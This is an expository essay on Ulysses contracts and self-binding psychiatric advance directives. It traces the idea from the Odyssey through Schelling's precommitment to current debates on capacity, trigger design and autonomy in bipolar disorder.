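# Ulysses Contracts: Authorizing Others in Advance to Override One's Later Refusal

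## What it means to authorize one's own future overriding

In a Ulysses contract, a person authorizes others, while well, to override a refusal that the person expects to make later. These contracts are usually used in psychiatry. Someone with bipolar disorder, an illness of recurring manic and depressive episodes, may ask doctors in writing to admit and treat them when the next mania begins, even if by then they insist that nothing is wrong. The name comes from Ulysses, the Roman name for the Greek hero Odysseus.

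In Book 12 of *The Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Odysseus about the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to an island from which they never come home. She advises him to plug his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, the crew should tie him upright to the mast, and if he begs them to let him go, they should tie him tighter. He repeats this to his men before they reach the island. When the Sirens sing, offering knowledge of everything that happens on earth, he wants to listen and signals with his brows for the crew to free him. Two of the men add more rope. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew remove the wax and untie him.

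Most modern versions keep the main elements of this story. A person foresees a change in his own judgment and gives an instruction before it happens. Other people carry out the instruction despite what he asks of them at the time, and they release him when the danger has passed. Homer's crew also have plain signs of when to act and when to stop, since they tighten the ropes when Odysseus pleads and untie him when the song fades. Such signs are much harder to write into a medical document.

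The analogy with medicine is still imperfect. Odysseus could have plugged his own ears with wax, but he takes the risk because he wants to hear the song. Circe's advice, according to the Dickinson College Commentaries, lets him experience the Sirens' power without suffering the consequences. People with bipolar disorder do not arrange a mania so that they can enjoy it safely. Odysseus's crew also cannot hear the Sirens or any reasons he might give for turning the ship, whereas a psychiatrist hears everything the patient says.

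### Precommitment and its forms

Tying oneself to a mast is a precommitment, an act meant to make a particular later choice impossible, ineffective or burdensome. Some political theorists read constitutions as the same sort of device. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1982) used a hotel room to show how precommitment differs from ordinary planning, in which an earlier choice serves a later preference. A traveller who expects to want the late film will normally ask for a room with a television. Schelling, knowing that he would want to watch and wishing that he wouldn't, would try to defeat that preference by asking for a room without one, and would even pay extra for a disconnected set.

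The simplest way to bind one's later self is to remove the option, as people do when they keep no liquor, sleeping pills or gun in the house. Others leave the option open but attach a penalty to it. Smokers bet their friends that they will quit, and savers choose Christmas accounts that penalize early withdrawal. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) mentions these accounts only to call them a misleading model for mania. A Ulysses contract instead authorizes another person to use force. Schelling's cases include the drinker who asks his friends beforehand to stop him from driving by whatever force it takes, and the parachute student who agrees that the instructor must push her out of the plane if she cannot make herself jump.

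A drinker who empties his liquor cabinet doesn't need anyone to enforce his decision later. If he instead gives a friend his car keys and authorizes her to keep them, she has to decide what to do when he demands them back. She has his earlier authorization (t1) and his present refusal (t2), and she can act on only one of them. Nearly all the difficulty of the subject comes from her having to choose between them while he stands in front of her, arguing.

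"Contract" is a slightly misleading word for what the drinker has made. In an ordinary contract, the person who receives a promise may release the person who gave it. As Schelling pointed out, this is why a promise to oneself has no legal force, because whoever makes it can also release himself from it. Under a Ulysses contract, the person who asked for restraint must not be able to release the other party from the duty to restrain. American law in 1982 made little provision for such agreements. A weight-loss resort could not hold a guest who asked to leave, whatever the guest had signed on arrival. People who feared what they might do could not commit themselves to an institution with the power to keep them unless they were already dangerous enough for a court to commit them anyway. Schelling compared their position to that of a Dr. Jekyll who could ask for a locked door but could not stop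 Mr. Hyde from having it opened. He thought the psychiatric proposal was in some ways "the epitome of our subject" and also an extreme case, since the method is incarceration.

### Directives for the silent and for the speaking

In medicine, people usually give this authorization through an advance directive, which contains their instructions for care when they can no longer decide. Gergel and Owen distinguish several kinds of advance decision. England's Mental Capacity Act lets adults refuse particular treatments in advance. People can also write down wishes that doctors should consider but need not follow, or appoint a proxy, such as a relative, to decide for them. Legislators designed these instruments mostly for dying patients and people with dementia or brain injury.

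Doctors typically consult an ordinary advance directive because the patient is unconscious or too impaired to form a view. They may worry that the document is unclear or out of date, but the patient is usually not objecting to what it says.

A person can use a psychiatric advance directive to request treatment in a future mental health crisis, refuse it, or do some of each. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) defines a self-binding directive as a psychiatric advance directive with an extra clause, in which the patient consents in advance to involuntary admission and treatment under specified conditions. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) describes two further differences. A patient can write and sign a standard psychiatric directive alone, while someone from the treatment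 team also signs a self-binding one. The patient also cannot revoke a self-binding directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

The document would be useless without that last feature, because the refusal it was written to override would cancel it just when it was needed.

A doctor who applies a self-binding directive faces a patient who is awake, often articulate, and refusing treatment. Del Villar and Ryan (2020), in *Self‐binding directives for mental health treatment*, include this resistance in their definition, describing people who bind themselves to treatment that they will probably resist when they need it. Other directives can also conflict with what a patient now says. Someone who ruled out a drug last year may ask for it today. But a doctor who honors that old refusal only withholds the drug, whereas a doctor who honors a self-binding directive may have to lock a door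 or hold someone down for an injection.

### Capacity, danger and the time between

Whether a refusal counts depends largely on decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and to communicate a choice. Capacity is specific to each decision, so a patient may be able to decide about a dental filling but not about lithium. Homer's crew, by contrast, followed their orders without needing to ask whether the song had disabled Odysseus's judgment.

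Eloquence is poor evidence of capacity in mania. Gergel and Owen explain that mania tends to impair insight into being ill and what lawyers call appreciation, the ability to apply to oneself information that one understands in the abstract. A patient may accurately describe what mania does to people yet deny having it. They cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment, and they report that patients often regain capacity in about a month. They call this pattern of loss and full recovery "fluctuating capacity" and distinguish it from shifts of mood and opinion within a single episode, which can be mistaken for returning judgment.

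The 97% figure describes people who were ill enough to be hospitalized, but a self-binding directive is supposed to take effect well before that, in the first days of an episode, when capacity may be declining or still intact.

Ordinary involuntary commitment, the legal procedure for detaining and treating someone who refuses, often uses a different test. Wording varies between countries, but many laws require that the person be a danger to themselves or others. In the United States, according to *Process Analysis of Judges’ Commitment Decisions* (1986), the dominant trend by the mid-1980s was toward this kind of public-safety rationale. Danger and an incapacity to decide about treatment often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

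Much of the damage that people with episodic illness want to prevent happens before anyone is in danger in the legal sense. Gergel and Owen describe a patient they call P, a 48-year-old former electrician with bipolar disorder who has been admitted to hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed, and someone took his car. His family usually recognize the early symptoms and tell his clinicians. By then P is already resisting treatment and seems to be coping, so the clinicians typically judge him below the threshold for compulsion. "They'll leave me on the street," he says, "to get worse and worse." The clinicians step in only after things have become much worse.

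For three years, P has asked, when well, for compulsory treatment at the start of an episode. He knows what he is requesting, since he has been through compulsory treatment many times and hates it. He has also listed his warning signs, which include fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", setting off on travels and talking about philosophical questions.

Patients whom Potthoff and colleagues interviewed in Germany gave similar reasons. During one patient's mania, coworkers had tried and failed to arrange a legal guardian so that the patient could be hospitalized. The patient had often wished since that they had succeeded, because of what the episode destroyed and the guilt that followed. Another thought that earlier admission would lead to earlier discharge. These harms are mostly to money, work, friendships and self-respect, and a statute based on physical danger will tend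 not to cover them until late. *Ulysses contracts in psychiatry*, an article in a Dutch psychiatric journal, accordingly treats these contracts as applying even when the patient refuses and the legal danger criterion is not met.

### Two kinds of self-binding directive

A directive that sets the danger criterion aside needs another condition, called the trigger, to determine when doctors may intervene. The most important choice in writing a trigger is whether to require a finding that the patient has lost capacity.

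A capacity-sensitive directive overrides only refusals made without decision-making capacity. Suppose a man has named fast speech and sudden travel plans as his warning signs. They appear, his team offers treatment, and he refuses. Under Gergel and Owen's proposed model, the team must then assess his capacity at once, using what he wrote about his illness as evidence. If he lacks capacity, they can detain and treat him along the lines he set out, and he cannot revoke the directive until his capacity returns. If he has capacity, his refusal stands and he can revoke the directive.

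A capacity-insensitive directive also overrides refusals made with capacity. Gergel and Owen give a Dutch example, a directive that authorized six weeks of compulsory admission and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if at least two of eight signs appeared. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, and neglecting to wash. As they describe it, the procedure did not require anyone to find that she could no longer decide for herself. Their objection is roughly that many healthy people also spend too much and have guests over in December.

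In terms of the ordinary legal tests, the man in the first example has asked doctors to drop the requirement of danger but keep the requirement of incapacity, while the woman in the second has asked them to drop both. The literature calls both arrangements "Ulysses contracts", though the requests are very different. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, say that such contracts are usually meant for a time when the patient is most likely still legally competent. One of their examples is addiction, where a craving does not generally remove capacity. Scholten and colleagues assume that overriding a refusal made with capacity is impermissible, so they consider only contracts that apply when the person lacks capacity. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether Ulysses contracts are acceptable arises because people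 are discussing different kinds.

### Where the idea came from

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, trace the promotion of these arrangements to the 1970s. Lundahl and colleagues place the first discussions in the 1980s, and the proposals that later writers cite most date from the early years of that decade. The psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert considered Ulysses contracts for patients with recurrent mania. Howell and colleagues wrote of "binding voluntary commitment" and held that it would be paternalistic to *refuse* patients the chance to make such a contract. In 1982, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser analyzed much the same arrangement under the name "voluntary commitment contract".

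Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist famous for denying that mental illness is an illness, proposed a document modelled on the last will and the living will in *The psychiatric will* (Szasz, 1982). People could use it to request involuntary treatment in advance if they dreaded psychosis, or to forbid psychiatrists to intervene if they dreaded psychiatrists. Szasz offered it as a mechanism that both supporters and opponents of involuntary psychiatry could accept. Because it could record a refusal as well as a request, it is closer to today's psychiatric advance directive in general than to the self-binding kind. The proposal was not wholly new. Lehmann (2014) notes that Szasz referred to the libertarian economist Walter Block for the idea of extending the protection of a will to psychiatric treatment, and that a former patient, Mary Ellen Redfield, had drafted and published her own advance directive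 in 1964.

Most of these labels are no longer used. Researchers in Europe now generally write "self-binding directive", and the Netherlands has had a statute providing for such directives since 2008. The older, looser term "Ulysses contract" remains in use and still covers cases, such as addiction, in which the person refusing may have full capacity to refuse.

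## How a self-binding directive works, from drafting to override

When Gergel and Owen wrote about P in 2015, he could not make a self-binding directive under English law, so they described how one could work for a man with his history. Other researchers have since added features to their design, mostly safeguards.

### Drafting while well

P's manias each last a few months. He would draft the directive between them, when he is close to his two adult children and pursues an interest in music. A clinician first has to establish that he has the capacity to do so, meaning that he can judge from past experience what treatment he will need. Gergel and Owen expect little trouble at this stage because people with bipolar disorder can fully recover capacity between episodes. Scholten and colleagues report that Dutch law nevertheless requires an independent physician to assess capacity.

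His consent also has to be informed. In *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) reviewed fifty articles on the reasons for and against these directives. They recommend telling anyone who wants to write one about the alternative treatments, the practical risks, and the possibility that staff will override what the person says in a crisis. P knows much of this from experience, so he is arguably better informed than most patients who sign a consent form before surgery. Somebody recovering from a first episode has less experience to draw on. In *Empfehlungen für die Implementierung von Odysseus-Verfügungen*, a set of German recommendations for putting the directives into practice, Scholten accordingly has in mind people who have already experienced detention and forced treatment, who tend to refuse help in a crisis, and who recover between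 episodes.

P can request only treatment that a clinician is willing to recommend. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed Dutch patients and professionals for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. One patient had asked in his directive for a drug that relieves the side effects of antipsychotics, instead of antipsychotics themselves, but his doctors did not give it to him.

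### What P would put in it

P has already supplied the core of the document, a list of warning signs that ranges from fast speech to "bible-bashing". He can also specify how many must appear before anyone acts. Suppose he chooses three.

The directive next covers treatment. P says that treatment at home does not suit him at these times. He wants admission under Section 3 of England's Mental Health Act, which permits detention and treatment for up to six months at first, though his clinician or a tribunal can discharge him sooner. Suppose he also names the drug that settled him last time, rules out another that he found unbearable, and sets a limit of four weeks. Other people would make different choices. The clinical psychologist Kay Jamison, who has bipolar disorder and once took a massive overdose of lithium, has written an agreement requesting hospital admission and electroconvulsive therapy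 if she reaches that state again, even if she is unwilling.

Scholten also recommends including the circumstances in which compulsion must stop, contact details for trusted people, and the signatures of everyone involved. Gergel and Owen would let P add instructions about his affairs and how far his family should be involved. For a man who once lost everything in his flat, naming someone to lock the door and keep the keys may matter as much as choosing a drug.

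Some of these terms bind more strongly than others. Under Gergel and Owen's proposal, staff must follow the treatment that P and his clinician agreed on unless new clinical information justifies a change. A researcher in Potthoff and colleagues' German focus group described the kind of case that needs this exception, a patient whose liver results have changed since the last episode. P's time limit, his second-choice treatments and his signs of recovery would only influence the clinician or the court. It seems the time limit should also be binding, since a patient has good reason to want a firm cap on how long others may use force. Dutch law requires every directive to state a maximum duration.

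### Pressure during drafting

P's psychiatrist has the power to detain him, and both of them know it in every discussion they have. Gergel and Owen borrow the term "coercion context" for this. Suppose the psychiatrist wants P to take medication permanently. P accepts that medication helps once a mania has begun, but he is not persuaded that it prevents the next one. The psychiatrist could easily reopen that argument in a meeting about the directive, and P might agree to terms he dislikes to keep the psychiatrist's goodwill. His children might, understandably, pressure him too. Thirteen of the fifty articles in Stephenson and colleagues' review raise the concern that others could use these directives to pressure people into accepting treatment or admission.

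Gergel and Owen still want the patient and clinician to write the document together, mainly at the patient's initiative. They resist giving a relative or lay advocate a formal role in drafting it and approving its use. Relatives can exert pressure of their own, may lack clinical understanding, and aren't supervised as hospital doctors are. Once P is manic, he may also become angry at or suspicious of a relative in that role. They also argue that mental health laws based on risk already give others greater power over P, because he faces repeated compulsion under them with no say in its terms. That may well be true, but it doesn't protect him from his psychiatrist.

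Most of the other proposals bring in a third person. Scholten and colleagues suggest a trusted relative or a neutral peer support worker. Dutch institutions employ "peer experts", people with their own experience of mental illness who are trained to guide patients. Some of van Melle and colleagues' interviewees thought a peer expert could mediate and make sure the patient's view got proper attention. A psychologist in the same study described a woman with an intellectual disability whose partner did not have one, and thought the partner and the professionals shared a responsibility to check each other's influence on what she wrote. The joint crisis plan, a related document that patients and their clinicians draw up together, provides a precedent. According to *Advance statements in mental healthcare*, a mental health professional from outside the treating team facilitates it.

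The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Gergel and Owen's objections apply mostly to someone who would have to approve the override. A peer worker who spends two afternoons with P while he is well and then leaves would not have to approve his detention. However, a peer worker employed by the hospital is only partly neutral.

Some evidence suggests that peer workers can do this job. A French trial from 2022, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, randomly assigned 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had all been compulsorily hospitalized. Those whom a peer worker helped to write a psychiatric advance directive had significantly fewer compulsory admissions than the control group. However, these directives were not self-binding, and the fall in admissions doesn't show whether the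 patients wrote more freely.

A structured template is a simpler safeguard. Stephenson and colleagues recommend one with prompts for refusals as well as requests, the conditions and maximum length of compulsion, and the people to contact. A blank space headed "treatments I refuse" makes it harder for a busy psychiatrist to skip the subject, but a completed form looks the same whether P filled it in freely or under pressure. P can also revoke the directive at any time while he has capacity. This is probably his best protection, provided he does not have to hand the revocation to the person who pressed him to sign.

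### The first signs and the timing problem

The directive does nothing until someone notices that P is changing. His family is most likely to notice first. One Dutch patient recalled that her sister had phoned the treatment team to report a relapse. The team said they had seen the patient the day before and found nothing wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

Relatives can also misuse what they see. A professional in Potthoff and colleagues' study imagined a family quarrel in which someone pulls out the directive and says "now the time has come". Participants therefore proposed that two professionals and someone close to the patient should all check the warning signs. P himself may help spot them. He told Gergel and Owen, "I often know subconsciously when I am unwell," and said that if he starts asking for appointments, he probably needs to be seen.

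Once his clinicians recognize the signs, they offer him the treatment he chose. He may take it, especially if they show him what he wrote. If he refuses, they must assess his capacity, which is the hardest step in the process.

When P is fully manic, he may believe that he is an inspired scientist who has read every book ever written, including those of the future, and that the hospital is monitoring him through a device in his head. An assessor would easily find that he lacks capacity. But by then he has been letting strangers into his home, who rob him, and going out to challenge crack dealers. In the first few days he is only quick and confident, and he can explain what the medication does and why he would rather not have it. Treatment would spare him the most harm then, but that is also when it is hardest to show that he has lost capacity. Gergel and colleagues call this difficulty the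 main concern holding back a widely accepted model. The change is usually gradual, and Gergel and Owen concede that the exact moment when a person loses capacity can be difficult to determine.

### Too early and too late

Participants in the German study recognized that an assessor can wrongly judge that a person has lost capacity or that they still have it. An invented example shows how the choice of trigger affects these errors.

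Suppose a man like P lists six warning signs, and over some years he has twenty spells of unusually high spirits. Twelve fade within a week or two, with his capacity intact throughout, and the other eight turn into mania. Suppose also, for the moment, that his directive leads straight to detention once he shows a set number of signs. The override comes too early if he still has capacity that day, and too late if he has already done himself serious damage.

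| Signs required | Overrides too early | Overrides too late |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10 | 0 |
| Three | 4 | 2 |
| Four | 1 | 5 |
| Five | 0 | 7 |

If the trigger is two signs, his clinicians never act too late, but they detain him ten times while he can still decide for himself. Seven of those detentions fall in harmless spells and three in the first days of a real mania. Raising the trigger to three signs prevents six of the premature detentions but results in two late ones. Raising it to four prevents three more premature detentions but adds three more late ones.

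Every row involves some error, so the best choice depends on how P weighs late overrides against premature ones. He should choose two signs if he thinks a late override is more than three times as bad as a premature one, and three signs if he thinks it is worse but less than three times as bad. P hates compulsory treatment but has lost his possessions for lack of it, so he would probably accept several premature detentions to avoid one late one, though another patient with the same illness might not. Whether anyone may accept premature detention for himself is a further question, since it means overriding a refusal made with capacity.

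Gergel and Owen's model makes the trade-off less severe because the signs lead to an assessment instead of a detention. If two signs are enough to trigger one, the man in the example would be assessed fifteen times, once in each of the eight manias and once in each of seven harmless spells. He has capacity at ten of these assessments, and if the assessors recognize this, a false alarm leads only to an awkward interview. He has lost capacity at the other five, and the outcome depends on whether the assessors can tell.

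### Personal indicators of lost capacity

Gergel and Owen propose letting P describe in advance what his own loss of capacity looks like. They think current assessments rely too much on how a person behaves and what he thinks about treatment on the day, without considering his history. A manic man's opinions may be coherent. He may have a religious reason for giving away his furniture and defend it with some skill. But an assessor should doubt his capacity because he never holds such views when he is well and, when well, has described them as part of his illness.

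P said that when he is manic, everything seems so real that he thinks he is well and "everybody else is making a wrong diagnosis". This belief would be a better indicator of lost capacity than fast speech, because it concerns his ability to apply what he knows about mania to himself. Gergel and Owen note that Washington and Pennsylvania have allowed people to name such indicators in an advance directive. Scholten's recommendations include them as an option.

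Suppose that the man has lost capacity in five of the fifteen assessments, and that assessors who go by the interview alone recognize two of those five and wrongly find incapacity in one of the other ten. If his list of indicators lets them recognize four of the five without making more mistakes among the ten, it has given them information they lacked. If they recognize four but also wrongly find incapacity in four of the ten, they have mostly become readier to find incapacity, which is much the same as lowering the trigger. Gergel and Owen have no measurements that would show which result to expect. They cite very good agreement between assessors who use structured methods in places where mania is common, but two assessors working from the same list can agree and both be wrong. They describe research on capacity in mania as being in its infancy and ask for tools designed for the milder states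 before and after mania.

A directive is hardest to apply in those milder states. One Dutch patient's directive says that "a bit of excitement is still okay", and the patient admitted that it was hard to tell where normal excitement ended. Suppose that in a warm week in May, P is talking faster than usual, has been talking about philosophy at dinner, and has bought a train ticket to Cornwall. That makes three signs. He is also sleeping, paying his bills and bothering nobody. One of his children rings the team, and a nurse offers him medication, which he turns down because he is in a good mood.

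The three signs prompted the assessment. If the assessors also count them as proof that P lacks capacity, the assessment becomes a formality, and P is in much the same position as the Dutch woman whose clinicians could detain her on any two of eight signs. Gergel and Owen criticize that arrangement, but they also tell assessors to use the listed behaviours in judging capacity, so their own model carries the same risk. To avoid it, the assessors need to ask about something other than P's speech and travel plans.

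They might ask what happened the last time he had a week like this. Suppose he answers that he lost everything in the flat, that it could be starting again, and that he will see them on Thursday but doesn't want tablets today. He is applying his history to himself, so he has capacity and his refusal stands, even if he turns out to be wrong. If he says instead that the doctors misdiagnosed him then and are doing so again, he fits his own description of himself when manic. He might also say that he knows how it looks, but that this time it is only the weather. He could say that whether he was well or three days from disaster, and P's indicators do not distinguish the two.

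The assessors can come back the next day, but an episode may develop between visits. The model permits an override only after a finding of incapacity, so P remains at liberty while they are in doubt. It therefore tends to err by intervening too late, which is the error he most wants to avoid. He asked for admission "even if I seem to still have some control", but under this model he would not be admitted during this week in May.

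### Review, override and revision

Suppose the good mood does not pass. By Sunday P has stopped sleeping, there are strangers in the flat, and he says the doctors have always been wrong about him. Participants in Potthoff and colleagues' study wanted more than one psychiatrist to assess capacity at this point, preferably the treating psychiatrist and an independent one. If both find that P lacks capacity, Scholten's recommendations still require a judge's approval before anyone uses force. Gergel and Owen would leave this review to the courts and tribunals that already oversee compulsory treatment, and would also have them check that staff respect the directive. The review has to be fast enough to keep up with the illness, and the Dutch procedure is often too slow.

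Staff then admit P and give him the drug he chose, probably over his objections. As he recovers, the assessors can make the same two errors in reverse. If they decide too soon that he has regained capacity, he can cancel the directive in the middle of an episode, and if they decide too late, they hold him when he is fit to decide for himself. Any signs of recovery that he listed would help them judge the timing.

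After his discharge, P and his clinicians review what happened, including whether the staff followed what he wrote. Gergel and Owen want someone to be accountable if the staff did not. P can also revise the document. The Dutch woman whose sister had raised the alarm said she learned more each time she fell ill and had been able to add which medicines she liked and disliked. P could similarly adjust his trigger. He might require four signs next time if his clinicians had detained him over a harmless week in May, or two if they had waited and he had lost another car.

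## Why an earlier decision might outrank a refusal made without capacity

Stephenson and colleagues sorted the reasons given for and against self-binding directives in the fifty articles they reviewed. The most common reason in favor, found in 38 articles, was that these directives promote the autonomy of the people who write them, while the most common reason against, found in 26, was that they diminish it.

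The reviewers counted a reason whenever an article mentioned it, even if the author then rejected it, so these numbers don't show how many authors accepted it. At least fourteen of the articles must contain both. Still, it is odd that the same word heads both lists.

Stephenson and colleagues think both claims may be true, because writers use "autonomy" in two senses. In one, a person is autonomous when he acts on his long-term plans, his considered judgments, or the desires he most wants to guide him. In the other, which is closer to everyday speech, he is autonomous when he can do what he wants at that moment. Philosophers call this negative liberty, following Isaiah Berlin. If P tells the nurse to leave on the Sunday when there are strangers in his flat, and the team detains him, he loses negative liberty. But he also has a better chance of keeping his home and staying close to his children,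 which is what he has been planning for when well.

Both sides can therefore describe P's situation correctly and still disagree about what to do. The reviewers suggest that anyone considering a directive should ask which kind of autonomy matters more to them. That is sensible advice for P, but it can't settle the dispute because it leaves the choice to P at t1, and the critics want to know why P at t1 should be the one to decide.

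### The argument from precedent autonomy

The usual answer appeals to precedent autonomy, the authority of a person's earlier competent decisions over what others do to them once they have lost capacity. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin is best known for applying the idea to dementia. For a capacity-sensitive directive, the argument runs as follows:

1. People with capacity may decide about their own future care.
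2. The person now refusing treatment lacks the capacity to decide about it.
3. The directive fits the situation that has arisen.
4. The person has not validly revoked it.
5. So the clinicians should follow it.

The argument requires only that the earlier decision was P's to make, wise or not, and that what he says on Sunday is not a decision of the same standing.

Premise 1 gets some support from the fact that people decide about their future care whenever they agree to surgery under anesthetic, but an anesthetized patient does not wake up with a different opinion. According to Delaere's *Practical Identity* (2010), the legal scholars Rebecca Dresser and John Robertson doubt that anyone's values are stable enough to support this kind of advance decision. People convert to a religion, or have a child and stop being reckless. Tolstoy's Ivan Ilyich concludes on his deathbed that he has lived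 his whole life badly. Delaere replies that a psychosis is usually a short interruption, after which people take up much the same life, and that the contract expires after a limited period and can be rewritten. P has to predict what he will care about over a few weeks, which is far easier than doing so for thirty years. The contract's short term also distinguishes his request from the slavery contract that John Stuart Mill thought void.

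That reply works less well against another worry in the review, that people may commit themselves to treatment because of internalized stigma. Someone who has absorbed other people's contempt for the mentally ill might sign away more than he should, and would probably do so again at every renewal. An expiry date would not help, but an independent person involved in the drafting might notice the problem.

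Premise 2 raises harder problems. *Mental Capacity* (Berghmans, Dickenson and Ter Meulen, 2004) explains that a finding of incapacity is partly a value judgment, because the assessor has to decide whether the patient's way of deciding is good enough to deserve respect. The finding also depends on the choice of test. In research the paper cites, tests of understanding, reasoning and appreciation each identified a different group of patients as impaired. The paper adds that some writers treat denial of illness as proof of incapacity, so a patient can lose the right to refuse by disagreeing with the psychiatrist's diagnosis. P's own indicator of lost capacity is the belief that everybody else has the diagnosis wrong, which seems to invite this mistake.

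The indicator compares P's current view with his own view when well, so an assessor who relies on it is not simply preferring her own opinion to his. Berghmans and colleagues also report broad agreement that the law should presume capacity, which puts the burden of proof on the clinician, and that an unwise choice does not prove incapacity. The assessor has to examine how the patient reached that choice.

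One way of assessing capacity would make the argument circular. Some ethicists demand more capacity for riskier decisions, so the same patient might have the capacity to accept a drug but not to refuse it. Opponents object that this confuses whether he can decide with whether others should let him. If P's assessors raise the standard because his refusal is dangerous, then "he lacks capacity" partly means "we ought to overrule him", and premise 2 assumes the argument's conclusion. It seems better to keep the standard fixed, at least when assessors apply a directive, even though some dangerous refusals will then stand.

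Premise 3 may be false because P wrote his directive with his past manias in mind, and the next one may be different. Four articles in the review mention the risk of failing to foresee what a crisis will involve, and two point out that nobody can accurately predict how it will escalate. *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) adapts Dresser's proposal for a clause listing the circumstances in which others should set the directive aside. P might accept a locked ward and an injection but want the staff to stop if they would have to strap him to a bed. However, he can only list the exceptions that occur to him. If something he never considered makes the directive a bad fit, premise 3 is false and the clinicians have to decide as they would without it.

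Premise 4 does not follow from premise 2. Someone who cannot competently refuse treatment presumably cannot competently cancel the directive either, but P might have changed his mind in March, while he was well, and put off telling anyone. By May he is manic and refusing treatment, and everyone mistakes a decision he made competently for a symptom. To make such cases rarer, a phone call should be enough to revoke a directive, and clinicians should periodically ask the author whether he still wants it. Some cases would still occur, so clinicians also need a way to recognize them.

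### Which self is authentic?

Capacity is a rather weak reason for preferring one decision to another. Many defenders of these directives want to make the stronger claim that the earlier decision was more truly the person's own. Stephenson and colleagues found eighteen articles that mention decisions by the "authentic" self as a reason for the directives, and only five that mention precedent autonomy.

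The best-known version comes from van Willigenburg and Delaere (2005), in *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts*. They reject the common defense that such a contract gives patients more control over themselves. A man whom nurses are holding down for an injection is not obviously governing himself. They argue instead that the contract protects authenticity, by preserving the guidance of a person's "deepest identity conferring concerns". For P, these would presumably include his children and his music.

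Somebody has to say which concerns are the deep ones, and mania makes this unusually difficult. Some people say afterward that mania revealed who they were, which people rarely say about a high fever. P does not say this, since he and those who know him regard him as himself when well and as a "different person" when manic. But Delaere reports interviews with Dutch patients who disagreed about it. One woman compared her manic self to an overtired child and said that without her madness she would become an icicle. She considered herself fully herself when manic: "The child is part of me." Another woman said that in mania she was like a fallen cupboard, with the contents of its drawers all over the floor. She found the episodes embarrassing and denied that they had any meaning.

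So the well self isn't always the authentic one. A defender might reply that each person can settle this for herself, and that people who value their mania need not write a directive. That is true, and a good reason never to make directives compulsory, but the person settles it while she is well. When manic, she might say that her well self is the false one, cautious and half asleep, and that it has no business giving orders. *Ulysses Contracts and the "Authentic Self"*, an essay in the medical humanities journal *Synapsis*, describes an oarsman with wax in his ears who must judge when the screaming man at the mast is fit to command again. The oarsman cannot find out by asking him which of his selves is real, because in either state he may disown the other.

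Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, avoids choosing between selves. He argues that a person has the authority to make a Ulysses contract only insofar as her will at t1 expresses the values she still holds at t2 better than what she says at t2 does. Suppose that P, on that Sunday, still loves his children and would be horrified to lose them, but cannot see that he is driving them away. The case for overriding him is then strong, because his directive expresses something he still values and his refusal of treatment works against it.

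Suppose instead he says that his children never mattered and that only his scientific discoveries do. He may have lost the old value, but it is more likely that the mania has hidden it for a few weeks, because it has come back after every previous episode. Clinicians would have much less reason to infer this about somebody in a first episode, who has no such history.

### Life stories and coherence

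Delaere's later work tries to explain why one version of a person's life should carry more authority than another. His main example is Alexandra, a woman with bipolar disorder. As one episode developed, she bought gadgets, reorganized the house while working full time, slept less, and wrote remarkable letters to newspapers and answers to the replies she expected. Her husband called the doctor, but she refused the drugs. She spent the night clearing out her study, and in the morning she threw the contents of the shower cubicle out of the skylight. She later remembered the episode as a tempting train ride that "shot through the universe".

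In Delaere's account, people are autonomous when they identify wholeheartedly with the story through which they understand their lives. If two stories conflict, the more coherent one has authority. It must be internally consistent and fit the facts and, to some extent, other people's accounts. Once she is well, Alexandra can tell a story that includes the train ride, her job and her marriage. The story she tells when manic leaves out important parts of her earlier life. The story she tells when well therefore has more authority, and accepting this doesn't require denying that she was Alexandra when manic.

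Coherence is more useful than an appeal to a hidden true self because other people can observe it, at least roughly. But Ivan Ilyich may be right in his deathbed verdict, even though it fits badly with everything he had believed. And if a person's story must also fit other people's accounts, those will include the psychiatrist's, which returns some power to the person whose influence the patient had reason to fear. Delaere answers that other people only assist and that the patient's own perspective remains authoritative, but he concedes that a psychotic person's reasons may sound quite coherent. The comparison is much easier on the morning when things are flying out of the skylight than some weeks earlier, when Alexandra is merely cheerful and busy.

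Widdershoven and Berghmans (2001), in *Advance directives in psychiatric care*, also start from narrative, but they give the doctor a larger part in it. They see the contract as part of a continuing story in which patient and doctor try to make sense of the recurring crises and gain some control over them. On this view, what P wrote in the spring belongs to a conversation that continues during and after the mania. A clinician would show him the document and ask what is different this time. If she overrode him, she would also owe him an explanation afterward.

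That is good guidance for clinicians, and it fits what P wants from the review after his discharge. It is less persuasive as a reason to override him. The doctor and patient do not have equal power over the story they tell together, since only the doctor can keep the other in the hospital. A shared story also doesn't determine what should happen when the patient wants to go home and the doctor wants him to stay.

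### Soft paternalism and its limits

According to Spellecy's *Reviving Ulysses Contracts* (2003), critics have called these contracts paternalistic since they were first proposed. Seventeen of the articles in Stephenson and colleagues' review mention this charge, and seven mention the opposite one, that it is paternalistic to stop people from making such contracts.

Defenders often reply that the paternalism involved is only soft. A soft paternalist overrides a person's choices for their own good only when they are made without capacity, whereas a hard paternalist also overrides choices made with capacity. Standing and Lawlor give the familiar example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in time, a bystander may hold him back. Once it is clear that he knows about the damage and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go. They use the example to defend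 the much more controversial practice of overriding patients who may still have capacity, but it fits patients without capacity better.

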